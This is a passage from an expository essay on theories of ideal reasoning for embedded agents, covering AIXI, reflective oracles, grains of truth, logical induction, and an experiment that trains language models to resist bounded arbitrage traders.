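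Another defence is that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that at some point stop responding to its actions and respond instead to a program in the robot's memory. In such a world, AIXI would have a reason to protect that program. But it would have to give this complicated hypothesis substantial weight before the first serious accident. A guardian could keep the robot safe while it learned, as parents do for a toddler. Any agent can make a mistake that it cannot undo, so this part of the problem is not specific to AIXI.

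Computation can also matter through its side effects. In one example, two robots get 2 points each if they cooperate. Robot A could instead exploit Robot B and get 3 points, leaving B with none, but working out how takes so much computation that A heats up. B defects if it senses this heat, and both then get 1 point. A should therefore limit its computation, but AIXItl can't, because it runs all its programs before every action.

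We could let AIXItl rewrite its own program, but the theorems about AIXItl would stop applying after the first rewrite. An ideal agent should do well at the game if a simpler program can. The objection that the game is unfair, because people can't stop their brains from producing heat either, would be a good defence of AIXItl only as a practical design.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

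Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way for programs to predict one another without contradiction. They imagine a *reflective oracle*, a device that takes a number p and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

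A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. But if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle should always have answered yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the rules allow a random answer.

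An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If action 1 is worth 0.6 and action 0 is worth 0.8, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer. The agent never runs the program it asks about, so two agents can reason about each other without looping forever.

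Suppose two such agents play matching pennies. If Player 1 chose heads more than half the time, the oracle's answers would lead Player 2 to choose tails every time. But then they would also lead Player 1 to choose tails every time, a contradiction. Choosing heads less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction, and the same reasoning applies to Player 2. Both must therefore choose heads exactly half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from an instruction to randomize.

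The paper uses a theorem about *fixed points* to prove that a reflective oracle exists. A fixed point here is a complete set of answers that remain correct when every program acts on them. The paper also proves that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium.

This result introduces another arbitrary choice, the choice of reflective oracle. Many games have several equilibria, and for each one there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Some oracles make both keep left, and others make both keep right. Perfect reasoning does not settle which side ideal drivers should choose. Their choice depends on the oracle, much as AIXI's behavior depends on its reference machine.

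### Learning about agents of equal power

The oracle lets agents predict each other if they already know the game and the players, but AIXI was supposed to learn such things from experience. For a Bayesian agent to learn how another agent behaves, its prior must normally contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other agent's actual policy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players of an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth and act optimally given their beliefs, they end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium.

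It is hard to find a set of policies for which this condition holds. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player expects the other to follow a policy of the form "cooperate until round t or until I defect, then defect forever", for some unknown t that may be infinite. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That response has the same form, so two players who reason this way can each have a grain of truth.

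The condition fails if we add *tit for tat*, a policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player whose opponent has just defected might now want to cooperate once, to find out whether the opponent will go back to cooperating. None of the policies in the set would do this. Adding more policies usually makes the best response more complicated, so the larger set doesn't contain it either. AIXI has the same problem because it considers only computable hypotheses, but its best response to them is incomputable.

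Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the problem with reflective oracles. Their set of hypotheses contains every environment that a program can produce with the help of a particular oracle, including environments that contain other agents with the same oracle. An agent can average over the whole set and choose its best action using nothing more powerful than the oracle. Ties between actions, one of the obstacles to computing AIXI's choices, are not a problem here because the oracle may answer at random when they occur. The ideal agent therefore belongs to its own set of hypotheses, as does every other agent like it.

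An ordinary computer can also approach one of these oracles by guessing repeatedly. In round k, it proposes answers to the first k questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs the relevant programs for k steps to check that the answers are consistent so far. If it can't extend its answers to the next round, it goes back and changes some. Each round has only finitely many possibilities, and a consistent oracle exists, so the answer to each question converges. This makes the ideal agent limit computable, which has not been proved for exact AIXI.

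#### When the game is unknown

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and Player 2 always chooses heads, so Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and Player 2 wins one-third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But if both have dogmatic priors, which make them nearly certain that they would lose all future reward if they changed, they will continue like this forever. Both have a grain of truth and act optimally given their beliefs.

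Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap because they sometimes act on less likely hypotheses. The paper proves that if all the agents use it, then in any computable environment the probability that each is playing almost the best response to the others approaches 1. They may not learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so they might respond badly if one of them did something new.

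*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach further and connects it with agents that predict themselves. It contrasts Bayesian players with those of classical game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, but a Bayesian who has noticed that the opponent usually plays rock will play paper. If the grain of truth condition holds, however, Bayesian players end up close to an equilibrium.

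The paper also identifies what may be the weakest assumption in this work, that all players use the same reflective oracle. It describes this assumption as hard to justify. Many reflective oracles exist, and two agents built in different places would have no obvious reason to share one. Some reflective oracles are limit computable and others are not, and any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. The paper leaves open whether the grain of truth problem has a solution that doesn't use reflective oracles.

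### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this approach, which they call *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and gain weight only by predicting the observations and rewards that follow. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, so a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting what the agent does.

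Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter studied almost the simplest possible environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this rule whatever the agent does, because a short program that copies the action is never wrong. Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns the rule for some sequences of actions. The probability it gives to the correct reward falls infinitely often below some fixed number less than 1.

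The failure comes from the probability lost to programs that stop printing. Hutter regarded this defect as minor, but it prevents joint AIXI's predictor from learning to copy a single bit. If we rescale the probabilities as Solomonoff did, the predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Nobody knows whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance.

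These results concern the worst possible sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI's choices may be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the hypotheses may never predict those choices well. But the worst sequence is uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose it. We still don't know whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter think the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is a much better approach, and perhaps an underappreciated one. Its actions come from a process that it can represent, so it doesn't have to treat them as if an adversary had chosen them. They think its main limitation is that it has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. They also discuss a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is just a collection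 of bits inside the environment's computation. This model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

#### Universes with similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents. To predict another agent, it may have to predict that agent's predictions of it, and so on without end. The reflective oracle again provides a fixed point, at which all these predictions are consistent. The agent's prior can then include its actual universe, so its predictions converge to the truth.

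An agent that predicts its own actions can learn about other agents by observing itself. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives much more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

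An agent that treats its own decision as evidence about what a copy of itself will do cooperates with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The agents that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe consider only what their actions cause. They would defect in a single round against a copy, because mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational. Both kinds of agent can predict perfectly, use a reflective oracle and maximise expected utility, yet they act differently in the same game, so an ideal embedded agent is not well defined until we choose a decision theory.

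Learning also ends differently in the new theory. Its agents converge to policies that are almost the best *according to their own beliefs*, including their beliefs about how similar they are to others. Two agents that differ in their beliefs about similarity might settle into different behaviour. The theory still needs a grain of truth, which it gets from reflective oracles, and no computer could run its universal agents exactly.

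### Should we want such a theory?

Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief that is as well founded for embedded agents as Bayesian theory is for agents outside the world they reason about. One objection is that this is the wrong goal.

The objection starts from the fact that theories of ideal reasoning usually take a set of practical strategies and define the ideal as a rule that considers all of them and follows whichever do best. Solomonoff's predictor does this for computable predictors. The rule is not a practical strategy, because no real agent can search through everything it could do. Any agent we can build follows one strategy from the set. A practical agent can average over several models or prefer simple ones if that helps, but doing so is already part of its single strategy. The ideal rule adds only the benefit of doing these things on a scale that no real agent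 can manage.

On this view, it is also misleading to say that a good practical agent approximates the ideal. A strong chess player often chooses the same moves as someone who consults every possible chess player and gives the most successful ones the most weight. But she isn't consulting anyone, and the comparison doesn't help explain why she plays well.

One could reply with an example from the history of computer chess. The program Shannon described for real machines, which looks only a few moves ahead, does seem like a cut-down version of his perfect player.

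However, the same ideal can have many approximations, some much better than others. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … converges to π, but its first term gives only 4. The first term of a series discovered by Ramanujan gives 3.1415927, which is correct to six decimal places. Both are truncated formulas for π, so truncation doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. Similarly, knowing that a chess program approximates perfect play isn't enough to judge whether it is any good, so we have to study how it saves computation.

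Demski and Garrabrant defend theory differently. They compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies an abstract model that is too slow to run, in order to understand something that also matters for faster programs. They agree that an ideal can be too unlike real agents to serve this purpose, and think AIXI has this problem. AIXI can teach us about the part of intelligence that resembles Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses, but embedded agents also have to solve other kinds of problems.

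Reflective oracles resolve part of the objection, because they allow an ideal agent to belong to the set of agents it reasons about. Matching pennies between equally powerful reasoners then has a consistent solution, which it lacked when each had to be more powerful than the other. But every agent in that set has access to an oracle that real computers can only approach, with no way of knowing how close they are. The theory is therefore of little help in working out how to reason when time is short. Logical induction does more to account for limited time, but the objection still applies, because its algorithm has to run for longer than the betting strategies it is designed to withstand.

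## How should a reasoner with limited time assign probabilities to unproved mathematics?

We can know exactly what program a computer is running and still not know what it will print. Its input might depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out the answer, for instance if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Garrabrant and colleagues call uncertainty about the coin *empirical* and uncertainty about the digit *logical*. Thinking alone can settle the question about the digit, because the answer follows from the definition of π, but it can't reveal how the coin landed.

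An agent with a reflective oracle could query the oracle for the digit, but people and computers have to act before working out everything that follows from what they know.

### Why ordinary probability theory gives no guidance

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must assign a probability of zero to its being a 7. In neither case can the reasoner assign 10%, as most people would.

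The Dutch book argument has the same problem. Suppose a reasoner gives a 10% probability to the digit being a 7, and will pay or accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy the ticket if the digit is a 7 and sell it otherwise. The reasoner is certain to lose, since the digit could not have been anything else. Only a *logically omniscient* reasoner, one that knows every consequence of what it knows, would be safe from every such bookmaker. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

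We could let the reasoner break the rule about A and B until someone proves that A implies B. This removes the impossible demand but doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before the proof, so a reasoner could give 99% to every unproved statement without breaking any rule.

Researchers responded by listing properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 of them from the literature, then focus on a weakened ban on Dutch books and try to derive as many of the others from it as they can.

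### A market in mathematical sentences

A reasoner can assign these probabilities by setting prices in an imaginary stock market where each mathematical sentence has its own shares. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner announces a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. A price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%.

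A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might list every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner sees this list and tries to assign high probabilities to provable sentences before they appear on it.

A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, based on the prices so far. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

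Many sentences stay unsettled for a long time, so we need a way to value their shares in the meantime. A *plausible world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, respects the meanings of words like "and" and "not", and agrees with everything on the list so far. In every plausible world, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so one share of each is worth exactly $1 in total. If the pair costs 90 cents, a trader who buys it is sure to gain 10 cents, even if the sentence is never proved or refuted. A trader who found such prices every day would have made $100 after 1,000 days without risk.

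Traders can also profit from patterns. Suppose shares in sentences of the form "this far-off digit of π is a 7" cost 5 cents each, and nobody has yet computed the digits. A trader can buy 100 shares for $5, and if a tenth of the digits are 7s, the shares will return about $10 once the deductive process settles them. A batch loses money if it contains fewer than five 7s. The chance of this is about 2% if the digits behave like random draws. But the trader can stake a small fraction of its money on each batch and wait for the results before buying the next. It can then never lose more than it started with, and its winnings have no upper limit. It would have no advantage if the shares cost 10 cents.

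Let Tᵢ be a trader's trades on day i, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be its net worth in world W from all its trades up to day n. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's worst position comes on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. By day 110 it has spent $55 on shares worth $110, and its profit grows by 50 cents every day after that.

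A *logical inductor* is a computable series of daily prices that no efficient trader exploits. A trader who happens to know one digit of π can still profit once from a bad price, but this doesn't count as exploitation, because making unlimited profit requires endless opportunities.

To prevent paradoxes, the theory also requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 60 cents, so they should sell. Without the restriction, a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, and no price would stop it from trading. If a trader's orders change continuously and it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there is a price in between at which it does not trade.

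### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one large trader, then finds prices at which the large trader cannot gain.

It begins with a numbered list of traders, made by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that fails to name its trades in time makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list, and the kth trader starts trading on day k.

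Some of these traders could run up unlimited losses and cancel out the gains of the others. The algorithm therefore makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down the copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the large trader. With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2.

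The algorithm then sets the day's prices. Suppose the large trader trades on only one sentence, and at a price of p dollars it would buy 0.7 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. The algorithm looks for a fixed point, which is a price that stays the same when we add the number of shares bought to it and cut off the result at 0 and 1. At 50 cents the trader would buy 0.2 shares, so that price is too low. At 70 cents it does not trade, so 70 cents is a fixed point. If the trader would buy at every price, the fixed point is $1, and nobody can profit by buying at that price because a share is worth at most $1.

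With many sentences, the demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that is a fixed point for all the sentences at once. The algorithm tries sets of fractions as prices until it finds one close enough to a fixed point that the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. That allows at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and less than $1 in total.

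So no efficient trader exploits these prices. If one did, some copy of it with a large enough budget would make unlimited profit. The large trader would receive a fixed share of that profit and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own profit would be unlimited too. That is impossible, because its profit is always below $1.

### What follows from being unexploitable

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit the flaw forever, which the definition rules out.

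#### Convergence and coherence

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of some sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and make 20 cents each time.

The limiting probabilities, P∞, are *coherent*, which means that they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Sentences that the axioms prove have probability 1, sentences that they refute have probability 0, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

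Part of this requires no skill at mathematics. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0 until a proof of it appeared, and then switch to 1. In the limit, it would give probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences. But it would be useless for judging a conjecture before a proof appeared.

#### Learning patterns before the proofs appear

A logical inductor does better than this program because it gives good prices early. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of provable sentences that some efficient program can generate. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

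For instance, suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. We can prove what it does on any particular input by running it. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2", and suppose the deductive process takes until day 2^n to confirm it. Then φ₄₀ will have no proof for about three billion years. But once the prices reflect the pattern, each new φₙ has a price near $1 by day n.

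If the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and start again. It would never risk more than the price of one share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. The same result holds if the sentences arrive at two a day, or n² of them by day n.

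The prices also become consistent with logical relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. In the example, the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on input n add up to nearly $1 by day n for large n, even though there has not been enough time to run the program. Similarly, if sentences come in groups of seven and exactly three in each group are true, the prices in each group eventually add up to about $3.

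Similar results hold for the halting problem. Suppose an efficient program writes out a series of programs. If they all eventually stop, the price on day n of "the nth program stops" approaches $1, however long the programs run. If none of them ever stops, the price on day n of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" approaches $0, for any computable function f.

#### Calibration

If a fixed fraction of the sentences in a series are true, but no efficient method can pick out which ones, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches that fraction. This theorem gives the 10% for digits of π, under the unproved assumption that the digits in question are hard to predict.

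A reasoner is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability are true. For a logical inductor, consider an efficiently generated series of sentences that the axioms either prove or refute, and select those whose price on their own day falls between a and b. If the selection never ends and the fraction of true sentences in it converges, it converges to a number between a and b. (The exact statement gives less weight to prices very close to a and b, because traders cannot respond to a sharp boundary.)

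The fraction might not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of sentences grouped into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. No one can do better than assign 50% to the sentences in a new block. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and a reasoner who said 50% each time looks badly wrong. In cases like this, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to the range from a to b.

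Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" claims come true too rarely can assign 80% to a few sentences it already knows are true. A stronger theorem addresses this trick by showing that, on any selection of sentences an efficient method can pick out using the prices, the average difference between price and truth keeps returning to zero. The average converges to zero if the method can check how earlier sentences in the selection turned out before each new prediction.

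#### Probabilities about its own probabilities

Sentences of arithmetic can describe programs, including the program that sets the prices. If the nth sentence in a series is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. This resembles the reflective oracle's answer to a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

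Over time, a logical inductor's current probability for a sentence also comes to match the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. So it does not keep giving a claim 30% today while expecting to give it 60% tomorrow.

*Self-trust* is a stronger property. Roughly, the current probability of φ, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least about p. Even if a logical inductor now assigns a conjecture a low probability, its probability for the conjecture, conditional on later assigning it more than 95%, is already at least about 95%. The exact theorem again uses a gradual threshold, because with a sharp one it would fail for sentences such as "this sentence's later probability is below 50%", which is false if its later probability is 50% or more.

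#### Predicting the outside world

A logical inductor can also predict data that mathematics does not determine. We add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, about which the axioms imply nothing, and let them stand for the bits of an observed sequence. For any finite string of bits σ,

P∞(σ) > C · M(σ),

where M is a universal semimeasure, the kind of prior that Solomonoff uses for prediction, and C is a positive constant that does not depend on σ. Compared with Solomonoff's prior, the limiting probabilities therefore never need more than a fixed number of extra bits to encode a sequence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise this as universal empirical induction "given enough time to think".

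The reverse inequality fails for every constant. P∞ gives positive probability to all of the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic being true, along with some consistent answer to every question they leave open. Under M, the probability of lists of such answers shrinks to zero as the lists get longer. Solomonoff's prior is therefore a poor starting point for reasoning about arithmetic, even for someone who could compute it.

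### What the theory does not provide

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that a good reasoner should have. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the definition captures something important about reasoning. The Dutch book argument supports probability theory in a similar way, by deriving several laws from one requirement. They still call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

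The logical induction algorithm is extremely slow. It has to simulate its traders and then find the day's prices by trial and error. For each set of prices it tries, it compares the large trader's gains under every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded. With only 30 sentences, there are more than a billion combinations.

The theorems also give no useful information about when the prices become good. "The price approaches $1" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price stays within that margin of $1, but that day could be the tenth or the 10¹⁰⁰th. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, or ruined them for the first trillion days. So we can't tell from any finite record of prices whether a reasoner meets the definition.

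The definition of a logical inductor also depends on which traders it must guard against. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that run in polynomial time, mainly because this is mathematically convenient. If traders were limited to about n² steps, inductors would run faster but miss more patterns. Allowing more powerful traders would set a stricter standard but require a slower algorithm. There is no strictest standard, because for any computable limit on running time there is a more generous computable one.

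Even with the traders fixed, the theory describes a class of reasoners, not a single best one. All logical inductors for the same axioms agree in the limit about every sentence that the axioms prove or refute. The theorems only loosely constrain the probabilities of *independent* sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor refute. If the shortest description of an independent sentence on some reference machine is κ bits long, its limiting probability is at least C · 2^(−κ) and at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ), for some constant C. Even if C were 1, these bounds would allow a sentence with a 10-bit description any probability from about 0.001 to 0.999. So the limit of this kind of reasoning depends partly on arbitrary choices. The dependence is much milder than AIXI's, because no choice can prevent a logical inductor from eventually learning an efficiently generated pattern of theorems.

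### Can the finished probabilities be computable?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that these conditions conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

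Their main target is a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and satisfies *Gaifman's condition*, which equates the probability that all numbers have some property with the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. This is much worse than being uncomputable, because arithmetic formulas can define many uncomputable quantities, at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Under these probabilities, a sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so a formula that defined them would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

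Mercier and colleagues then replace truth with provability. Arithmetic can define the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

Their theorem about truth does not apply to logical inductors, which in the limit are certain only of what the axioms prove. But a logical inductor never finishes, for a similar reason. If a program could compute P∞ to within 1/4, it could sort provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether the result was above or below 1/2. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for Peano arithmetic, even if it may give any answer for independent sentences. A logical inductor thus satisfies Putnam's conditions only in part, because its daily prices are computable but become fully coherent only in the limit, which no program can compute.

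Logical inductors also violate Gaifman's condition. Consider the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, a logical inductor becomes certain, for each particular length, that no proof up to that length leads to a contradiction. But the axioms can't prove the general claim, so its limiting probability stays below 1, even though a mathematician who had checked every case might reasonably expect to be sure. Demski and Will Sawin showed in 2013 that no probabilities with computable approximations can satisfy Gaifman's condition, avoid certainty about unproved sentences, and meet even a weak standard of coherence all at once.

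### Is logical induction about the limit or the way there?

Ngo groups logical induction with AIXI as a study of intelligence at its limit. Demski says he understands why but strongly disagrees. He thinks the main contribution of logical induction was to make the theory of rationality more bounded. It treats rationality as a matter of how a reasoner improves, no longer as an ideal the reasoner approaches.

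The theorems about convergence, coherence and the universal semimeasure support Ngo's reading because they describe P∞, a limit no computer ever reaches. An even stronger reason for it is that a logical inductor can assign bad probabilities on any finite number of days and still be a logical inductor, because the definition depends only on how it behaves as time goes to infinity.

Demski can point to the theorem about learning patterns. The program that waits for proofs ends up with the same probabilities for provable and refutable sentences as a logical inductor, so comparing only their final probabilities for those sentences would not distinguish them. Logical induction does distinguish them, because it requires the price of the nth sentence to be good by day n. Demski's own 2012 algorithm has probabilities that become coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say the main appeal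 of theirs is that its beliefs become reasonable in time to be useful. The definition of logical induction also takes limited computing power into account directly, since it protects the reasoner only against efficient traders.

A logical inductor has unlimited time but not unlimited computing power, so Demski is right that it is a different kind of object from AIXI. Its behaviour before it reaches the limit is also the most original part of the theory. But the theorems guarantee that it learns patterns ahead of the proofs only from some unknown day onwards, so a reasoner with one hour and a difficult conjecture cannot use them to decide what probability to give. Demski thinks it needs so much computing power because the theory starts from an ideal and tries to make it practical.

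### Training language models against traders

We can measure the probability a language model gives a statement by asking whether the statement is true and measuring how likely the model is to answer yes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) borrows the idea of bounded traders from logical induction to test and train language models.

Dragonevskiy's traders can combine only a few logically related statements at a time. A trader limited to two can bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two different wordings. A trader limited to three can bet on "A", "if A then B" and "B". Dragonevskiy measures a model's incoherence by the largest profit per dollar staked that such a trader can guarantee. Checking all the statements together is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method, so he proposes grading models by how many statements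 a trader must combine to guarantee a profit against them.

He also proves that a model can predict text perfectly and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a model learns from two authors who write equal amounts. One always asserts some claim, and 70% of her writing is formal. The other always denies it, and 70% of his writing is informal. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 30 cents, sell it at 70, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

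One could object that the model is perfectly rational, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim. Predicting text well and holding consistent beliefs about the world are therefore different goals, and training for the first does not automatically produce the second.

In his experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answers to questions in a single format were already close to coherent, but bets across formats or on negations could still earn a sure profit of up to 15 cents per dollar. When he trained a model to resist the traders, the profit from negations fell by a factor of about a hundred. The improvement carried over to a more complex pattern he had not trained on, which seems to go beyond what his theory predicted.

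But half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. This could happen because a model that says 50% to every statement can never lose to a trader who bets on a statement and its negation. That strategy fails in logical induction because the deductive process settles many sentences and traders can profit by buying the true ones. Dragonevskiy fixed the problem by adding a term that rewards calibration, which plays a role similar to that of the deductive process. The models then became more coherent without becoming less accurate.

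The results are less encouraging for the largest model. Its measured incoherence was close to zero, but it was also almost certain of most of its answers, so Dragonevskiy attributes part of its coherence to overconfidence. If a model is sure that a false claim is true and that its negation is false, no set of bets on the two can guarantee a profit against it whichever is true. He adds that the training does not reduce factual errors.

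### From probabilities to decisions

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction when two programs can read each other's source code and must decide whether to cooperate. One program might search for a proof that the other will cooperate, but the search may take too long. In the meantime, a logical inductor would assign a probability to the sentence "the other program cooperates". For a single unfamiliar opponent, however, the theorems guarantee nothing about this probability. They would be relevant only over a long series of opponents whose behaviour followed some pattern.

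An agent also has to decide what to think about. A logical inductor works on more and more sentences every day, whether or not they matter, while an agent with an hour to choose an investment should spend it on questions about investments. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer replace the market with an agent that faces a series of decisions, such as whether to accept bets on remote digits of π. Each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts its reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose actions earn the predicted rewards. The agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff, but this guarantee, like those for logical inductors, holds only in the long run.

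Choosing an action also brings back the question of what would happen if a deterministic program that will choose A chose B instead. Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ in the usual way, as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. But as the agent works out that it will choose A, the price of "my program chooses B" falls towards zero. If that price is 0.0002 and the price of "my program chooses B and the outcome is good" is 0.0001, the probability of a good outcome given B is 50%. An error of 0.0001 in the second price could change this to 0% or 100%. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether logical inductors give reasonable answers to such questions.

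## Is there one ideal way to make decisions?

An agent with unlimited computing power could compare its options perfectly if it knew what would happen under each one. Decision theorists disagree about what "would happen" means. Two agents with the same beliefs and goals, and unlimited computing power, can therefore make opposite choices if they define it differently.

### Newcomb's problem

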